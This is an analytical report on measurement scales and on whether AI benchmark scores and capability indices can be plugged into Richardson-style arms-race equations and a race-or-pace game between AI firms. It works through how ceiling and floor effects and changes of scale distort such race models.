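# Benchmark scores and capability indices as variables in mathematical models of AI races

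## Race equations, benchmarks and kinds of measurement scale

An AI race is a contest in which companies or countries try to build more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals, and in which each side's effort depends partly on how the others are doing. Economists and mathematicians describe such contests with equations that usually represent the capability of each rival's AI as a number and track how that number changes over months or years. AI researchers publish many numbers about capability, such as percentages on tests, ratings, indices and the length of the tasks that a system can finish. Whether any of these can be used in the equations depends on what kind of measurement it is and what arithmetic the equations perform on it. Because people use "model" for both the equations and an AI system such as GPT-5, this report calls the equations a "race model" and the system an "AI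 model".

### Richardson's two equations

The usual starting point is the work of Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a Quaker physicist who made his name in the mathematics of weather and who began to write down the causes of war as equations while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares their place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics. Richardson wrote x for one country's level of arms and y for the other's:

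dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The expression dx/dt is the rate at which x changes with time t, for example in warships per year. An equation that relates such a rate to present levels is a differential equation. The state variables here are x and y, the quantities whose present values, together with the equations, determine how the system changes next. Anyone who knows today's x and y and the constants can calculate the levels a moment later, and can repeat the calculation to find later levels.

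The rate at which x changes depends on three terms. The reaction term, ky, makes a country arm faster the more arms its rival has. The fatigue term, −ax, slows its arming as its own arms become a burden. The grievance term, g, is a constant that does not depend on either side's arms, and the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quote Richardson's remark that it is negative when a country's prevailing mood is contentment. The other country's equation has l, b and h in place of k, a and g.

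If a and b are 0.5 per year, k and l are 0.3, and g and h are 4, both countries settle at 20 units of arms, where the rate of change is 0.3 × 20 − 0.5 × 20 + 4 = 0. If k and l are 0.6 instead, two arsenals that start out equal grow exponentially. In general, the resting point is stable when ab > kl. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret this condition as economic self-restraint outweighing mutual fear. They also show that it is no longer sufficient when countries respond late. By their formula, the arsenals in the first example would oscillate more and more widely if both countries acted on information more than about two years old.

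Richardson also tried a variant in which a country reacts to the gap y − x instead of to y alone. With positive constants, this version always stabilizes. Because arms races do happen, he judged it inadequate to describe them.

### What Richardson could count

To test his equations, Richardson used the pre-1914 defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He treated the alliances as symmetrical (k = l and a = b), so he could add the two equations and track the combined budget. It rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913, while the yearly increase grew from £5.6 million to £50.3 million. Plotted against the combined budget, the increases fall close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.73 per year. This slope is k − a in the model, so a positive value means that reaction exceeded fatigue and the race was unstable. Richardson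 also subtracted trade between the two sides, as a sign of goodwill, but held it constant.

Four points on a line are weak evidence, but each step of Richardson's arithmetic makes sense because a pound is the same amount in every figure he used. He added French spending to Russian, subtracted one year's total from the next, and set pounds of exports against pounds of armament. The British policy of the time, to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, likewise requires that the sizes of navies can be added.

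None of this made the choice of variable obvious. As Smith points out, Richardson's equations do not specify what x and y refer to, and later writers have read them as spending, warships, warheads, missile accuracy or hostility. Lowe and Alcock (1969) used total casualties in *The Vietnam War as a Richardson Process*. Spending, the usual choice, is an input, and two countries may spend the same amount but get different amounts of military capability. Estimates of spending also depend on the exchange rate the researcher picks. There was some evidence of a stable relation between the military budgets of India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997, but it seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Measurement was therefore difficult for arms races too, although the disagreement was largely about which countable quantity to use.

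There is no obvious thing to count in AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts nuclear weapons, whose power a state can demonstrate physically, with claims about AI capability, which are hard to substantiate because the product is software and vendors have a history of concealing how much of the work humans did. The inputs to AI can be counted, and *AI Sovereignty* (2026) ties national power to one of them, a country's total computing capacity in zettaFLOPS (one zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ operations per second). But Smith's objection about inputs applies here too. Researchers have to rely on tests to measure the output.

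### Benchmarks and the numbers built on them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. They give a model each task, compare its response with a reference answer or some other criterion, and record 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score is usually the percentage of ones.

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, imagine 100 language models that each answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions. This produces a table of 100,000 ones and zeros, and a leaderboard keeps only each model's average. They ask whether this amounts to measurement, and compare it with a mercury thermometer, whose reading people trust as a measure of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. Nobody has an equivalent account of how capability turns into correct answers. If one AI model gets 86% on MMLU, a well-known benchmark of exam-style questions,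 and another gets 84%, it is unclear what ability the questions test, whether it is one ability or several, and whether other questions from the same subjects would reverse the order. Scores also vary by chance, and on a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 85% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

A race model would need the unobserved ability that produces the answers. Statisticians call this latent capability, written C here, and infer it from scores with a statistical model.

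Other published measures go beyond a single test. A capability index combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks into one number. For instance, the research organisation Epoch AI scales its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A head-to-head rating comes from people choosing the better of two AI models' answers, and the difference between two ratings corresponds to the chance that one model beats the other. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

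### Stevens's four scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured, but its members never agreed. Their test case was a loudness scale by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who replied with a short paper whose vocabulary is still standard. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) defines measurement as the assignment of numerals to things by a rule. Different rules produce different kinds of scale, and one can identify the kind by asking how far the numbers could change and still serve their purpose.

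His classification relies on monotone transformations, which relabel values, keeping their order but possibly changing the distances between them.

| Scale | What has meaning | Allowed changes | Temperature | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Serial numbers of thermometers | Candidate numbers |
| Ordinal | Order | Any monotone transformation that keeps the order | Cold = 1, mild = 2, hot = 3 | Raw marks, as a measure of knowledge |
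| Interval | Order and equal differences | Multiply by a positive constant, add any constant | Celsius, Fahrenheit | Standardised scores, if the units really are equal |
| Ratio | All of these, and ratios | Multiply by a positive constant | Kelvin | Minutes taken to finish |

Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal, which means that the size of a difference is meaningful, but ratios are meaningful only on a ratio scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. Readings of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius convert to 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit, so equal steps stay equal. However, 68 is only 1.36 times 50, so it is wrong to call 20 degrees Celsius "twice as hot" as 10. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, and on it the warmer of these two readings is about 3.5% higher.

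An ordinal scale gives much less information, only the order of the scores. Suppose two pairs of pupils are marked out of ten, and one pair gets 1 and 9 while the other gets 4 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. Replacing each mark with its square root keeps all four pupils in the same order, but the averages become 2 and about 2.12, which puts the second pair ahead. If the marks carry only order, there is no fact about which pair did better on average.

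A raw test mark can be a ratio scale or only an ordinal one, depending on what it is used to measure, and the same is true of a benchmark score. Stevens treats counts as ratio scales, and 80 correct answers are certainly twice as many as 40. Yet his later table of examples, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists raw scores as ordinal and standardised scores, with a question mark, as interval. As a count of correct answers, a mark has a true zero and equal units, but it may only rank pupils by what they know, because ten extra marks on easy questions need not take the same increase in knowledge as ten on hard ones. A benchmark percentage is likewise a ratio scale for tasks solved, but we can infer little from that about what kind of scale it is for C.

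In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who apply Stevens's typology ignore both early criticisms of it and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens was less strict than his reputation suggests. He admitted that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, and said that the averages are wrong to the extent that the intervals are unequal. It therefore seems better to use his typology to check whether a conclusion holds under every relabelling the data permit than to use it to forbid particular calculations.

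### Capability in existing race models

The right-hand side of Richardson's equation multiplies two levels by constants and subtracts one product from the other, and the left-hand side is a difference over time. These operations require more than a ranking of the levels. A race equation therefore seems to need at least an interval scale, and possibly a true zero, while a benchmark score taken as a measure of capability guarantees order at most. Which type of scale in Stevens's scheme does each capability measure provide, and which type does a given race equation need?

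Recent models mostly include capability as a variable without specifying how to measure it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study of AI systems that improve AI, describes a common approach that uses differential equations to relate the growth of capability to its current level. It notes that much recent work models efficiency instead, which avoids the "extremely thorny" problem of measuring intelligence. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a constant times its rival's. If that constant is one half, a rival's gain of ten units cancels a domestic gain of five, which is meaningful only if capability can be measured in units.

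Other models use test results directly in their equations. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the American and Chinese economies, sets the efficiency of American AI at 688 and divides that by one plus the benchmark gap to get the Chinese figure. Under this assumption, a 10% gap in test performance lowers productive efficiency by about 9%. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which is not about a race, calibrates its machine-capability variable to frontier AI models' test scores in selected domains and divides it by a composite centred on 100, like an IQ. The benchmark value of that ratio is 0.543, and it rises to 0.719 without the two domains for long-term memory.

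A handful of preprint and web searches in October 2026 found no published work that fits Richardson's own equations to AI benchmark scores or index values, which is some evidence, but not proof, that none exists. The closest work found was Nagaraj and Lee (2026), *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, which models an arms race whose state variables are the AI capabilities of a cyber attacker and a defender. Its parameters are illustrative and not calibrated to data. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, uses real data from the head-to-head leaderboard LM Arena, but its model is a game in which developers choose where to invest. It finds that developers improve more in the categories where they lag. This looks much like the variant Richardson discarded, in which each side reacts to the gap, though comparing the sizes of improvements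 assumes a cardinal scale.

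## How changing the capability scale changes a race equation

One can test whether a race equation needs a cardinal scale by changing the scale and working out how the equation changes. Falmagne and Narens (1983), in *Scales and Meaningfulness of Quantitative Laws*, quote the usual form of this test, due to the mathematician Fred Roberts, under which a statement about measurements is meaningful if and only if its truth does not depend on which permitted scale is used. Their example is the claim that Stendhal weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen, which is true in pounds exactly when it is true in kilograms.

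### A new unit and a new zero

Suppose a researcher replaces Richardson's x and y with X = px + q and Y = py + q, where p is positive, as an interval scale allows. Since X changes p times as fast as x,

dX/dt = p(ky − ax + g)

Writing x as (X − q)/p and y as (Y − q)/p turns this into

dX/dt = kY − aX + [pg + q(a − k)]

The reaction constant k and the fatigue constant a are the same as before, and so are l and b in the other country's equation. Richardson's race is stable when ab > kl, so a researcher with only an interval scale can still work out whether the race is stable.

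The grievance term is different because it depends on where the scale puts its zero. Suppose that two developers' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index followed Richardson's equations with a = b = 0.5, k = l = 0.3 and g = h = 24. Both scores would settle at 120. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it could have set them at 0 and 1, which corresponds to p = 0.05 and q = −6.5. The grievance term would then be 0.05 × 24 − 6.5 × 0.2 = −0.1. Richardson interpreted a negative value as contentment, but here it results only from the choice of anchors. The sign is meaningful only if zero on the scale represents no capability.

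The one exception is when a equals k. The right-hand side then depends only on the gap y − x, which is the same wherever the scale's zero is set, so the shift q drops out.

### Separate units for each rival

The two rivals might not share a unit at all. With the cyber attacker and defender that Nagaraj and Lee model, for instance, there is no obvious reason to measure both capabilities in the same points. Let X = p₁x and Y = p₂y. The equations become

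dX/dt = (kp₁/p₂)Y − aX + p₁g

dY/dt = (lp₂/p₁)X − bY + p₂h

Rescaling one rival's capability changes both reaction constants but not their product, kl. If a researcher multiplies the second rival's capability scores by ten, k falls from 0.3 to 0.03 and l rises from 0.3 to 3. Their product stays at 0.09, below ab, which is 0.25. Giving each scale its own zero point would change only the constant terms. The stability test therefore works even when the two capabilities are measured on unrelated scales.

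Most other comparisons between the rivals need a common scale. With separate units, k > l no longer means that the first rival is more reactive, and it is meaningless to say that either is ahead. Richardson also relied on a common unit when he added the two alliances' budgets, since he had assumed k = l.

### A curved change of scale

An ordinal scale allows far more than new units and zeros. Let u = exp(x) and v = exp(y), where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The exponential always rises with x, so it keeps every value in order, but it stretches the distances at the top. By the chain rule, u changes at u times the rate of x:

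du/dt = u(k ln v − a ln u + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which undoes the exponential. The equation is not linear, so a and k no longer multiply the levels, but it describes the same race. In the first example of the previous section, both countries settled at 20. They now settle at exp(20), about 485 million. If something pushes both slightly above that level, the disturbance still fades at a rate of 0.2 per year, because near the resting point a displacement in u is a fixed multiple of the displacement in x. The same reasoning applies to any smooth increasing change of scale whose slope at the resting point is not zero.

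The change of scale therefore preserves stability as long as the researcher transforms the equation together with the variable. In practice, researchers often fit a linear equation to scores without asking whether the scale suits it. The table shows how this can go wrong. It follows two identical rivals that stay level with each other, so one series describes both.

| Year | x | Increase over the next year | u = exp(x) | Increase over the next year |
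|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.72 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 0.64 | 6.05 | 5.42 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 0.51 | 11.47 | 7.67 |
| 4 | 2.95 | | 19.14 | |

Richardson tested his model by plotting yearly increases against levels. On the x scale, the four increases fall on a line with a slope of −0.2, so fatigue exceeds reaction and the race will settle at 5. On the u scale, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of about 0.55, with a correlation of about 0.99. A researcher who followed Richardson's reasoning would conclude that reaction exceeds fatigue and the race is unstable, but u will settle at about 148. The yearly increases in u keep growing until year 8, so it would take a long time for new data to reveal the mistake.

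u is a valid measure of capability, but the race is linear in x, so a model that assumes it is linear in u is wrong. The hypothesis that capability follows a linear equation is incomplete without a scale, and choosing a scale does not imply any particular equation. A race model assumes both a scale and an equation, and data can only test the two together.

### What survives each change

The next table applies Roberts's test to the statements people most often want to make about a race. For statements about stability, it assumes that the researcher also transforms the equation.

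| Statement | Same new unit and zero for both rivals | Separate units and zeros | Same curved change for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is ahead | Survives | Lost | Survives |
| When one rival overtakes the other | Survives | Lost | Survives |
| Whether a resting point is stable | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Whether one rival's growth is speeding up | Survives | Survives | Lost |
| Whether the gap is widening | Survives | Lost | Lost |
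| Which rival is growing faster | Survives | Lost | Survives only at equal levels |
| Which year had the higher combined capability | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| Whether grievance is positive | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Whether one rival is twice as capable | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The last column matters for benchmark scores, which may only rank systems. A curved change of scale multiplies each growth rate by the slope of the curve at the current level. Two rivals at different levels get different multipliers, so the slower one can become the faster one on the new scale. If both pass through the same level, even at different dates, their growth rates there get the same multiplier, so it still makes sense to say that one passed through it twice as fast as the other.

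Changing the capability scale can change whether a rival's progress appears to accelerate. If a rival's capability rises by one unit a year, its growth speeds up on an exponential scale and slows down on a square-root scale, although nothing about the rival has changed. The gap between rivals also depends on the scale. If a leader goes from 3 to 4 while a follower goes from 1 to 2, the gap stays at 2 on the original scale but grows from about 17 to about 47 when each score x is replaced by e^x. If both keep up this pace, the follower is two years behind on either scale, because rescaling doesn't change the date on which a rival passes a given level.

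### Luce's attempt to deduce laws from scales

If the scale limits which equations make sense, it might also determine which equation to use. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed something close to this in a 1959 paper on psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical intensity. Under his "Principle of Theory Construction", which Falmagne and Narens reproduce, a permitted change to the scale of an input should lead only to a permitted change in the output. The mathematical structure of the theory should also stay the same, although its parameter values may change.

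The scale types of the input and output strongly restrict the form of the law relating them. Suppose both are on ratio scales and the input doubles because the researcher has halved its unit. The output may then change only by a constant factor. The law f(x) = x² meets this condition because every output is multiplied by four, but f(x) = x² + x fails because the factor depends on x. The only continuous laws that meet the condition for every choice of unit are a constant times a power of x. If both quantities are on interval scales, the law must be a straight line. A researcher who knew the scale types would therefore know the form of the law before collecting any data.

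In 1962 William Rozeboom objected that the principle was ambiguous, and, according to Falmagne and Narens, Luce recognised this in his reply the same year. One relevant ambiguity is whether a law's constants may change when the scale does. The fraction of a radioactive sample that remains after time t is exp(−t/c), which is not a power of t, although time is on a ratio scale. The law still holds when the units change because c is also a length of time. Switching from years to months multiplies both t and c by twelve and leaves the fraction unchanged. A constant with units can offset a change of scale in this way, and Luce's argument restricts the law only if no constant does so.

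Richardson's equation can stay linear when the capability scale changes because its constants can adjust. A new zero changes g, and separate units for the rivals change k and l. A result from Falmagne and Narens explains why k and l have to change. It covers two-input laws whose constants do not adjust to the units. If the inputs have separate ratio scales, as brightness and duration do in the law for how visible a brief flash of light is, they can combine only as a product of powers. If they share a ratio scale, as two electric charges do, a weighted sum of powers is also possible. Richardson's ky − ax is a sum, so when the rivals have separate units, at least one constant must convert between them.

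Luce updated his theory in 1990 to cover experiments in which people match sensations from different senses, as Narens and Mausfeld (1992) note. Falmagne and Doble (2016), in *Meaningfulness as a 'Principle of Theory Construction'*, formally defined meaningfulness and used it, with some other fairly weak conditions, to derive the Pythagorean theorem and other laws. Falmagne and Narens had earlier been wary of simply equating scientific laws with meaningful ones, remarking that science is concerned with what is, not with what should be.

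For AI capability, knowing the type of scale is not enough to identify the race equation. An interval scale is compatible with Richardson's equation, because adjusting g can offset a change in the zero point, but it is also compatible with other equations whose constants can be adjusted in the same way. An ordinal scale does not rule out any particular pattern of growth. If x grows at a constant speed, a suitable smooth relabelling can make it grow at any positive speed at each level. Evidence for a race equation therefore has to include evidence about the scale.

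### Two firms that can race or pace

A recent economic model shows that a race equation can depend on many assumptions about its capability scale. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to "pace the frontier", that is, to slow capability growth so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would do this without government intervention.

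Each firm chooses a development speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed) at every moment. Its capability, A_i, is its starting level plus the integral of its speed, which means the running total of all the progress it has made. A safety threshold, standing for the state of safety research or of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between zero and one. (This g has nothing to do with Richardson's grievance term.) Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profit at the rate

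exp(αA_i − βA_j)

where A_j is the rival's capability and α is larger than β. Its own progress raises its profit and the rival's progress lowers it, but if both advance equally, both earn more.

The risk of disaster depends on D, the leading firm's capability minus the safety threshold. There is no risk when D is zero or less. When D is positive, disaster has a hazard rate, or probability per unit of time, that never falls as D rises. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the risk immediately, because capabilities above the threshold stay risky until the threshold rises to meet them.

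Consider two firms that start level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If both go at full speed, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both keep to the threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk. With a discount rate r and a constant hazard λ above the threshold, the value of each path, as a multiple of current profit, is

racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

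Pacing is worth more than racing when λ > (1 − g)(α − β), meaning that the extra risk from racing exceeds the extra growth in profit. If the hazard rises with D, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.

Their main result concerns Markov perfect equilibria. In these, each firm's choice depends only on the current state, here the two capabilities and the threshold, and neither firm can gain by choosing differently. There are two cutoffs:

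- When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing at all times is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of this kind keeps two level firms on the threshold forever.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

When the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs, both firms can be stuck in a race that both would prefer to avoid. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and they choose an effective hazard of 0.9. By the formulas above, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing about 0.34. Yet if a firm is sure that its rival will always race, it does worse by slowing down. A leader that starts 0.1 ahead gets 0.3396 if it keeps to the threshold until its rival catches up and then races, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the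 start.

### Which scale the pacing result needs

Suppose we measure capability in points, with 20 points to each of Fudenberg and Koh's units, and also move the zero. If time is in years, full speed becomes 20 points a year and the safety threshold rises by 10 points a year. A point adds less to profit than a unit did, so α falls to 0.1 and β to 0.05. The lower cutoff is now (20 − 10) × (0.1 − 0.05), which is 0.5 as before. Moving the zero multiplies all profits by the same constant, which does not affect any choice, and it leaves D unchanged if the threshold shifts by the same amount. An interval scale is therefore enough for this result. Unlike Richardson's stability test, the result needs one scale for both firms and the safety threshold, because D depends on which firm is ahead and by how much that firm exceeds the threshold.

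A nonlinear change of scale causes more problems than a linear one. If B = exp(A), a firm's full speed equals B instead of being constant, so the firm adds more points each year as it becomes more capable. Profit becomes a ratio of powers, and the hazard depends on the ratio of the frontier to the threshold. If every term is converted consistently, the game and its equilibria stay the same, but there are no longer constant speeds to put into the formula.

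A researcher might use the formula anyway. Suppose α, β and g are the same as before, the hazard is a constant 0.55, and the firms start at A = 0. In the first year, a racing firm goes from 1 to 2.72 on the B scale and the safety threshold goes from 1 to 1.65, so their average speeds are 1.72 and 0.65. Over this range, each point of a firm's own capability adds about 1.16 to the logarithm of its profit, and each point of its rival's capability subtracts about 0.58. The lower cutoff is then (1.72 − 0.65) × (1.16 − 0.58), or about 0.62. Because 0.55 is below 0.62, the researcher would conclude that the firms cannot sustain pacing. In fact they can, because the hazard is above the correct cutoff of 0.5.

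Fudenberg and Koh's formula therefore requires a single scale on which full-speed progress is constant, profit is exponential, and the hazard depends on a difference. One of these properties can easily be made true by definition. For example, if full speed depends only on the level a firm has reached, measuring capability in years of full-speed development makes full speed constant. Whether profit is exponential and the hazard depends on a difference on that same scale must then be checked empirically. I expect at least one of these conditions to fail for most published indices, but testing this would require data on revenue and risk.

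Fudenberg and Koh chose exponential profit for simplicity, but they also prove a version of their result for a much wider class of profit functions. This version lets firms respond to the whole history of play and puts an upper limit on the hazard. Two firms with equal capability can then sustain permanent pacing if and only if, at every capability level from the start onwards, pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. This condition compares sums of money, so it doesn't require exponential profit, but it still assumes constant speeds and a hazard that depends on a difference.

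Other results depend on the shape of a curve. For instance, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours pacing. To show this, they assume that the hazard is concave in D, meaning that each further unit above the threshold adds no more risk than the one before. A nonlinear change of scale can make a concave relation convex, so anyone checking the assumption would first have to know that the units of capability are equal.

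### A payoff that subtracts the rival's capability

A much simpler payoff raises the same problem. Suppose that a country's security is m_i − ψm_j, its own AI capability minus a constant ψ times its rival's. With M = pm + q for both countries, it becomes

M_i − ψM_j = p(m_i − ψm_j) + q(1 − ψ)

Changing the unit and zero of the capability scale does not change how a country ranks its outcomes. But unless ψ is 1, it can change whether the country's security is positive or negative.

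A nonlinear change of scale can even reverse a country's preferences. Suppose its payoff is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, with ψ = ½. If the country stays at 4 and its rival stays at 2, its payoff is 3. If both advance to 5, its payoff is 2.5, so it prefers that both stay put. If capability is instead measured as 2 to the power m, where m is the original level, then 4, 2 and 5 become 16, 4 and 32. With the same payoff formula, the two outcomes are now worth 14 and 16, and the country prefers that both advance.

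## Ceilings and floors: how a bounded score distorts a race

A benchmark percentage cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100, while capability has no known upper limit. Converting capability into a percentage is therefore nonlinear and compresses differences at both ends of the scale. If a researcher puts percentages straight into a race equation, some patterns in the results will come from the test rather than the rivals.

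### Steady progress on a bounded test

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), assume that score and capability are related by

s = σ(α(C − D))

Here s is the score as a fraction, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. C is the AI model's latent capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%. The slope α, or discrimination, is large when the tasks are all about equally hard. Ho and colleagues chose the curve for simplicity. They supposed that scores rise roughly linearly with capability until the benchmark is too easy, and the logistic curve smooths the sharp bends in that pattern.

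What this curve does to a race equation is this report's own derivation, not theirs. Suppose that capability grows at a constant speed v. By the chain rule,

ds/dt = αv·s(1 − s)

Near the ceiling s is almost 1, so s(1 − s) is almost 1 − s, and

ds/dt ≈ αv − αv·s

This is Richardson's equation without the reaction term. The first αv replaces grievance and the second replaces fatigue. But the developer has not slowed down, and the apparent fatigue comes entirely from the test.

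Near the floor, 1 − s is almost 1, so ds/dt ≈ αv·s and the score grows exponentially. By Richardson's test, this growth would look like an unstable race. The same AI model can be near the ceiling on one benchmark and near the floor on another. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems.

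The ceiling can also hide real acceleration. If v changes, the score's growth speeds up only when dv/dt is greater than αv²(2s − 1). With a slope of 0.2 per index point, a speed of 15 points a year and a score of 95%, the speed would have to be rising by more than 40 points a year, each year, for the score's growth to stop slowing.

### Two rivals who never get closer

Suppose two developers each gain 15 index points a year and the follower is always 5 points behind. They take a benchmark with α = 0.2, and the leader scores 50% in year 0.

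| Year | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 2.9 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 19.5 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 0.4 |

The follower is four months behind the leader throughout, but its scores make it seem to fall far behind and then catch up almost completely. The gap in scores peaks at about 24.5 percentage points two months into year 0, when the leader is as far above the benchmark's difficulty as the follower is below it.

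Fitting Richardson's equations to the last part of this race would give a precise but wrong answer. For two rivals with the same constants, the gap between them shrinks at the rate a + k, and their combined level approaches its resting point at the rate a − k. Close to the ceiling, both rates are αv, which is 3 per year here. The fit would therefore give a fatigue constant of 3, a reaction constant of zero and a stable resting point at 100%, even though there is no fatigue or resting point on the index scale.

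A bounded score also limits anything a model calculates from it. If a researcher used this benchmark to measure capability in Fudenberg and Koh's game, the leader's score could increase by only 0.2 percentage points after year 2, so the modelled risk of disaster would hardly rise even if the leader kept gaining 15 index points a year.

Published scores show the same compression near 0% and 100%, where Epoch AI warns that a wide range of ECI values correspond to similar scores. On GSM8K, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 90% and GPT-4o mini scores 91%, although their ECI values in the same dataset are 122.2 and 126.1. On OTIS Mock AIME, Llama 3-8B and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 both score 1%, with ECI values of 116.4 and 125.7. Epoch AI calculates the index partly from these scores, so these examples illustrate the curve but don't independently test it.

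### Undoing the curve with logits

An obvious remedy is to run the curve backwards. The logit of a score is ln(s/(1 − s)), and

C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α

If the logistic curve is correct and the scores are exact, this recovers the 5-point gap in every year of the example. But scores are never exact, and the formula magnifies errors near 0% and 100%. A small error in s changes inferred capability by the error divided by αs(1 − s). With α = 0.2, an error of one percentage point changes inferred capability by 0.2 index points when the score is 50% and by about 2.6 when it is 98%. Scores of 97% and 99% are 5.6 index points apart, which is more than the gap between the two rivals.

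How much this matters depends on the source of the error. Chance variation in which tasks a model solves gets smaller near the ceiling, because the standard error of a score s on n tasks is √(s(1 − s)/n). In index points, this part of the error is therefore only about 3.6 times as large at 98% as at 50%. Even so, telling the rivals in the example race apart at the usual 95% confidence level takes about 33 tasks in year 0 and about 2,000 in year 2.

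Other errors need not shrink, including those from wrong answer keys and from differences in the harness, the software through which an AI model receives its tasks and uses tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured that score on a harness with context-management features designed by OpenAI. On the Foundation's standard harness, the same AI model scored 62.7%. If α were 0.2, the two scores would be 32 index points apart, or about two years of progress in the example race.

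### Guessing and faulty tasks

The logistic curve runs from 0% to 100%, but many benchmarks do not. Ho and colleagues note that random guessing gives 25% on four-option questions, and that errors in a benchmark can hold scores below 100%. If f is the floor and c is the ceiling, the curve becomes

s = f + (c − f)·σ(α(C − D))

Suppose 5% of the tasks in the example have wrong answer keys, so no AI model can score above 95%. A researcher who doesn't know this takes ordinary logits and calculates a gap of 4.8 index points in year 0, 3.1 in year 1 and 0.4 in year 2. The gap again falsely appears to close, even though the researcher has applied the recommended correction.

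A rough estimate of the ceiling does not help much. If the researcher allows for faulty tasks but sets the ceiling at 96% instead of 95%, the leader in year 2 appears to be about 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, when the true figure is 30.

Guessing causes a similar distortion at the bottom of the scale. On a four-option test, a developer that advances in a year from 25 index points below the benchmark's difficulty to 10 points below it raises its score only from 25.5% to 33.9%. Converting those scores with an ordinary logit, which doesn't correct for guessing, shows a gain of 2 index points instead of 15.

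### How long a benchmark stays useful

A benchmark is most informative about capability while scores are in the middle of the curve. At a constant speed, a score takes 2 ln 9/(αv), or about 4.4/(αv), years to rise from 10% to 90%. That is almost 18 months in the example race. A steeper benchmark separates close rivals better, but they pass through its useful range sooner. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. If saturating means going from 10% to 90%, this corresponds to αv between about 1.5 and 4.4 per year.

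FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, was near the short end of that range. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, or six of 48 problems. Gemini 3 Pro then held the record at 19% until GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before it*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

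Epoch AI then corrected the problem set. On the new version, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. By then AI had solved every problem at least once, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

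Drawing one curve through all these scores would be a mistake, because correcting the problems can change both D and α. The rise from 38% to 75% therefore mixes progress with a change of test. Separating the two would require scores for the same AI models on both versions.

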